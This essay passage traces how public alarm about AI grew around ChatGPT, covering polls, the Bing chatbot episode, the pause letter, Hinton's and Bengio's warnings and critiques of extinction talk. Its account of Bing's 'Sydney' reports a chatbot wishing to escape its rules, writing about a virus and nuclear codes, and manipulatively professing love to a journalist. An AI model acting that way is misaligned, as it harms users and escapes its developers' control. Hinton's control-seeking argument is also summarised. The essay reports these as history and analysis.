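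ChatGPT's human manner, however, was less new than its usefulness. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then pick the person. The judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time when it had no instructions to adopt a human persona. When the newer GPT-4.5 had such instructions, they picked it 73% of the time. Seeming human evidently depends a great deal on style, and ELIZA could already do it to some extent.

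The chat format explains the alarm only if seeing a mind in the machine also makes people afraid. ELIZA's users mostly trusted it and confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to develop it into an automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum, who knew how it worked, was the one alarmed, because others opened up to it so readily.

Research on more recent systems also finds more trust than fear, with an important exception. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *From tools to thieves* (2025), collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like, and people who chose such metaphors tended to trust AI more. Concern in the Pew surveys stayed flat over roughly the same period, but it should have risen if seeing AI as human-like makes people worry.

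The exception is when people think a machine can feel. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that a computer unnerved people more when they read that it could feel than when they read that it could plan and act. In an experiment with 410 people by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), participants who thought a language model was intelligent took its advice more often, but those who credited it with experiences such as emotions took it somewhat less often. Refusing advice is very different from fearing extinction, so this is only indirect evidence about alarm.

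OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid giving that more disturbing impression. Leike told Heaven that the chatbot was supposed to make clear that it was an AI and not assume an identity it didn't have. The raters liked this so much that ChatGPT started using the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" without anyone writing it into the rules. If people are frightened by chatbots that seem to have feelings, Bing's more emotional chatbot of February 2023 was more likely to alarm them than ChatGPT.

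Most of the newly worried Americans had never used ChatGPT, so they can't have come to see a mind in it through their own conversations. They may have done so through other people's. John Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. A screenshot of a chat needs no explanation, because the reader can see what the person asked and how well the machine answered.

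People can see a mind in a machine without talking to it. The South Koreans who spoke of AlphaGo as a threatening "other" had only watched it play Go.

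## What did GPT-4 and the expert warnings of 2023 add?

For ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, much of the news about it concerned homework, office work and the contest between Microsoft and Google. The coverage became more alarming from mid-February 2023, and by the end of May the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. All of this happened between the two Pew surveys that show the jump in concern, so the warnings could have caused it.

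### February: Bing's chatbot

On 7 February, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and gave a small group of testers access. One of them was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour exchange with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February.

Roose asked the chatbot what its "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. It said that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When Roose pressed it, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter apparently deleted the message. Later it said its name was Sydney, told Roose that it loved him and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave a sensible answer and then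 went back to declaring its love.

Roose had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots before, and had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA. He admitted that he had pushed Bing's chatbot on purpose, and wrote that it wasn't sentient and was only predicting which words fitted the conversation. He still had trouble sleeping afterwards. He had thought the biggest problem with chatbots was factual errors, but now he worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

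Microsoft and OpenAI soon tried to reassure the public (Mollman, 2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the model, and it began cutting them off after five exchanges.

Fortune (2023) reported that the new Bing had run on GPT-4 since its launch, so Roose had been talking to an early version of the model a month before OpenAI announced it. But few people could use Bing's chatbot in February, and a month later more than four in ten Americans had still heard nothing about even ChatGPT. The episode probably unsettled journalists and people in technology more than it did the wider public.

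### March: GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying subscribers on 14 March (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). Free users still got the older model, so their experience of ChatGPT didn't change that day. Even subscribers could be confused. One wrote on OpenAI's forum that after they switched to GPT-4, the chatbot called itself GPT-3 and denied that GPT-4 existed. A reply confirmed that this was a known problem. If GPT-4 alarmed most people, it must have been because of what they heard about it.

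Much of what the public heard came from the Future of Life Institute, which had stayed fairly calm about AlphaGo. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't agree on one quickly.

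The letter covered both everyday harms and catastrophe. Its signatories asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda and take over all our jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us, so someone who cared only about unemployment could agree with part of it.

Little of the letter's argument was new, judging by its notes. To support the claim that AI could pose profound risks, the institute listed twelve works, eleven of them from 2022 or earlier. For its other main claim, that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", it cited much more recent evidence, two papers about GPT-4. Researchers had been warning about AI's risks for years, and GPT-4 gave them a reason to call those risks urgent.

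More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed the letter at first, according to Fortune (2023), and the total eventually passed 31,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in Time that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. When a Fox News reporter quoted this at a White House briefing on 30 March, people in the room laughed. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, raising extinction in public was still embarrassing, much as Yudkowsky had expected in 2017.

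### May: Hinton, the Senate and the extinction statement

On 1 May, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In the article's best-known quotation, he said it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He was blunter about extinction in other interviews that week. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reported that he also told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but that he thought they soon might be.

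By mid-May 2023 officials were alarmed about AI, but not always about the same thing as the experts. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

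Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

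The statement's preamble said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to overcome this obstacle, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm, because the organisers wanted to make worry respectable by letting everyone see who else was worried. The alarm was imperfect because the signatories didn't say how near the danger was or what anyone should do about it.

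The press release for the extinction statement also cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, and presented the statement as confirming a growing public feeling. The statement was the most famous warning of 2023, but it came after the poll and so could not have contributed to that result, though the pause letter and Hinton's interviews could have.

### What changed Hinton's mind

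Hinton has named several AI systems in explaining his change of mind, most clearly Google's language model PaLM. The public could not use PaLM when Google announced it, but its research paper had helped to alarm LessWrong users in April 2022. When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked what had changed, Hinton said he was shocked that PaLM "could explain why a joke was funny". He told the same story in a conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

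According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton told a conference on 3 May that models like GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning, and knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*, which covered the same talk, concluded that GPT-4 especially had changed his view. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that in October he cited ChatGPT and PaLM as examples of the rapid progress that had worried him.

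Hinton told Lazarus that Google had owned chatbots for a long time and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them, but that it had to compete once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft. On this account, PaLM persuaded Hinton that AI might become more intelligent than people, and ChatGPT removed one reason to think that companies would be careful with it.

The other half of Hinton's argument did not depend on any one product. He said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than the programs meant to imitate them. He changed his mind partly because of how digital networks share what they learn. A network stores its knowledge as numbers, so thousands of identical copies can learn from different material and then pass the results to one another. He compared this to a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. People have to explain what they know in sentences,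 which is slow. Computers had been able to copy files for decades, so the new factor must have been evidence that the networks were clever enough for this advantage to matter.

Hinton feared that people would lose control of AI. He argued that a system that can set its own intermediate goals would soon learn that more control helps with almost any other goal, and that people would find it hard to restrain something much more intelligent than themselves.

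When Lazarus pressed Hinton for the chance that AI would kill billions of people, Hinton offered 50%, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should treat them as equally likely. He called this a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal. The argument is weak, because dividing the future into three outcomes would have given one in three, so the number is better read as an admission of ignorance than as a forecast.

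About a year passed between Google's announcement of PaLM and Hinton's warning. He told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months, so his worry predated the warning. He was also getting older and finding technical work harder, and he thought that anyone who works for a company censors themselves a little. The delay may have helped him reach the public. In April 2022 a newspaper would have had to explain what a language model was before explaining why one had frightened him, but by May 2023 most of that explanation could be replaced by a mention of ChatGPT.

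### What changed Bengio's mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. A week later, in a post on his website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but an unexpected acceleration in AI development had changed his opinion. He was particularly concerned that machines could now hold conversations and pretend to be human, which people could exploit for political purposes.

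PaLM and GPT-3.5 both existed a year before Bengio wrote this, but evidently neither had been enough to change his mind. He has said in later interviews that his view shifted in the first months of 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and that thinking about his young grandson's future made the danger feel real to him.

Hinton and Bengio reached the same conclusion in different ways. Hinton's most vivid example was a system that the public couldn't use, and he might have become alarmed without ChatGPT. Bengio attributed more of his alarm to the systems that everyone else was discussing. Both men were explaining their motives in hindsight, which people don't always do accurately. But neither had an obvious reason to credit one company's model over another's, although Hinton repeatedly praised Google and might have felt some loyalty to it.

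### Can social media date the change in mood?

Opinion polls are too infrequent to show whether the mood changed in February, March or May. Social media posts have exact dates, so they could in principle show when it changed.

The more careful of two attempts to measure GPT-4's effect on opinion used posts from Weibo. *Last Week with ChatGPT* collected 145,219 posts about ChatGPT from its launch until 4 May 2023 and divided them at GPT-4's release. A language model labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral. Before GPT-4, 18.4% of posts about AI in general were negative and 7.6% were positive. Afterwards, significantly fewer were neutral, and the word "safe" became more frequent, which the paper describes as a possible sign of concern.

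In posts about education, however, the negative share fell from 15% to 12.2% and the positive share rose from 2.3% to 4.4%. In posts about exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. The researchers suggest this happened because GPT-4 was better, people had become used to chatbots, and schools had started to take countermeasures. They conclude that GPT-4 on the whole improved how people saw such programs, the opposite of what we would expect if its release had set off a general alarm.

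But about 77% of the 24,647 users who posted after GPT-4 had not posted in the period before it, so the shares could have changed without anyone changing their mind. The subjects changed too. Posts that matched the word "cheating" fell from 1,569 in 105 days to 138 in 51 days, or from about 15 a day to fewer than 3, so part of the improvement on exams may only mean that people were talking less about cheating.

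The dates don't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of other events either. The Chinese company Baidu released its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, and the second period also includes the pause letter and the news about Hinton. The study is also weak evidence about what alarmed people in the United States or Britain, because it describes China, where people could use ChatGPT only by getting around restrictions.

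In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) analysed 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023. They write that online discussion surged in April 2023 and connect the surge with the release of GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and they give no monthly counts, so the study is of limited use for dating the change.

If discussion did surge in April, the pause letter fits the timing slightly better than GPT-4 does, because the press began reporting on it in the last days of March. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT fits equally well, and it gave people something to argue about that was unrelated to extinction. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban at the end of March over privacy and lifted it about a month later, after OpenAI introduced new controls.

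Qi and colleagues used a program to sort the comments into groups by vocabulary. The largest group, with 1,488 comments, was about consciousness and intelligence. Another 893 comments were about AI's effect on society, and 581 were about job losses. None of the ten largest groups was specifically about extinction. Comments on consciousness and jobs were more often negative than positive, while those on practical uses of GPT models were more often positive.

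Even this comes from an unusual group, since a fifth of all the comments were from a single forum about the technological singularity, the idea that AI will one day improve itself at runaway speed. If extinction was not a main subject there in the spring of 2023, it seems unlikely to have dominated conversations elsewhere.

### Did the warnings move the public?

The best argument that the warnings added to public alarm is their timing. They also reached people who had never used a chatbot but could still see Hinton on television. These people made up most of the newly worried.

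Experiments support the idea that such news can frighten people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate social harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least for the few minutes before they answered questions.

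The surveys of 2023 suggest that the real warnings had a smaller effect than their fame implies. Most of Monmouth's respondents were already worried in January, before any of the events described here. The pause letter's "profound risks" wording made no difference to YouGov's result in April, and daily worry barely rose after the extinction statement. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, since most respondents may already have heard the news, but a large effect should have been easier to see.

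Public concern also extended beyond what the warnings covered. A sentence about extinction probably would not turn people in Switzerland against automated loan decisions unless it made them distrust AI as a whole.

A month-by-month count of news stories about extinction would help settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one. The newspaper studies discussed earlier count coverage of danger in general.

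Governments reacted more clearly than the public did. In 2016 the White House concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. Six days earlier, according to the University of Toronto, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had called on governments and companies to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Officials had many reasons to act, including lobbying and rivalry with China, but the order probably would not have taken that form without the spring's warnings.

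### Why earlier warnings had less effect

Famous people had said much the same eight years before. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Hawking, Musk and thousands of others signed. Altman's statement about the greatest threat to humanity, which Blumenthal quoted in the Senate, comes from a blog post he wrote the next month.

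Expert warnings in 2015 apparently did not set off public alarm, which suggests that warnings alone were not enough and that by 2023 ChatGPT had created an audience for them. When a scientist talked about dangerous machines, people who had seen a chatbot write an essay, or had heard about one, could now picture a real example instead of relying on films as they had in 2015.

However, the earlier warnings may not have failed. Monmouth first asked Americans about extinction in 2015, just after those warnings, and many were already worried. No earlier poll included the same question, so we can't rule out that the warnings raised that worry a great deal.

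The warnings were also different. The 2015 open letter called for research to make AI safe and beneficial, which would not have required any company to stop doing anything. Sceptics could object that Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, who made cars and rockets, were not AI researchers. In 2023, the people who had invented the technology and those who were selling it issued warnings within about ten weeks. That might have made the warnings more persuasive even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

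A better comparison would look at how people received the same warning before and after ChatGPT, and one case comes close. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About half of those who answered the relevant question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Few people outside the field noticed. In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors opened a New York Times opinion article with the result, and it then appeared in news reports around the world.

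The survey hadn't changed, and it had always been open to criticism because most of the people invited didn't take part. But editors and readers now wanted to know what AI researchers thought. This is only one example, and GPT-4 had come out ten days before the article, so it can't show that ChatGPT alone made the difference. It does suggest that an expert opinion almost nobody noticed one year can be front-page news the next.

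ChatGPT also helped prompt the warnings. The pause letter said that laboratories had entered an out-of-control race in "recent months", and Hinton blamed that race on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's chatbot. If they were right, ChatGPT's popularity led companies to hurry, this led scientists to speak out, and their warnings worried the public. An explanation based only on the warnings would leave out ChatGPT's role in prompting them.

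### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspected from the beginning that the fear was manufactured. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes Brian Merchant, the newspaper's technology columnist, who argued that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, so businesses may want to buy it. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested another motive, influence over regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then got a say when politicians wrote the laws. Altman's proposal for licences, which a large company could get more easily than a small one, fits this suspicion.

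Musk was also in an awkward position. He signed a letter asking for a pause on models better than OpenAI's, and the Los Angeles Times notes that he was soon reported to be backing a ChatGPT competitor.

These motives may explain why some executives signed, but they don't explain the warnings as a whole well. No executive from the major AI companies backed the pause letter, and a pause would have stopped their most valuable work. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had quit his job. Altman had written about AI's threat to humanity ten months before OpenAI existed, when he had no chatbot to sell. The most cynical reading also doesn't easily explain why Meta, which had as much to gain from hype as its rivals, refused to join.

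Kantrowitz also called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque, but some of it was public. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded research on AI risk for years, had published a grant of about $5 million to the centre. This makes it less likely that AI companies ran the campaign, although the foundation had earlier given money to OpenAI.

An executive can also believe a warning and profit from it. Altman's sincerity matters for judging him, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger is real, and it matters even less for explaining public opinion, because insincere warnings can frighten people as easily as sincere ones. Evidence that concern appeared only after the campaign began would support the claim that the fear was manufactured, but the Monmouth poll of January 2023 suggests that people were already concerned.

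### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics thought the warnings were about the wrong thing. The first of the twelve works that the Future of Life Institute listed in support of its letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper covers harms such as biased text and the environmental damage from large models. At the end of March the four researchers published a reply arguing that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds and ignored people whom companies were already harming by exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power.

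Some AI researchers disagreed with the predictions. In the conversation that Information Age reported, Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's talk of extinction "an interesting thought experiment" and was more hopeful that people would act in time. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* also found people in the field who cautioned against alarmism.

The organisers of the warnings replied that there was no need to choose. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the industry and governments should deal with misinformation and malicious use while also preparing for threats to human existence. But newspapers have limited space and politicians have limited time, so a promise to care about both is weak evidence that both would get enough attention.

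The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi more directly test the charge that talk of extinction crowds out other worries, at least among the public. People who read catastrophic headlines did not become less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

The participants saw a few headlines once, however, while people in 2023 heard about extinction for months. The experiments also measured what individuals worry about, but Bender, Gebru and their colleagues were at least as concerned about what regulators and journalists would spend their time on, which a survey experiment can't measure. Biden's executive order is some evidence against them, since it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. Britain is a better example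 for the critics. Its government held an international summit in November 2023 that concentrated on the risks of the most advanced AI, and trade unions and campaigners complained that it had left out the people AI was already affecting.
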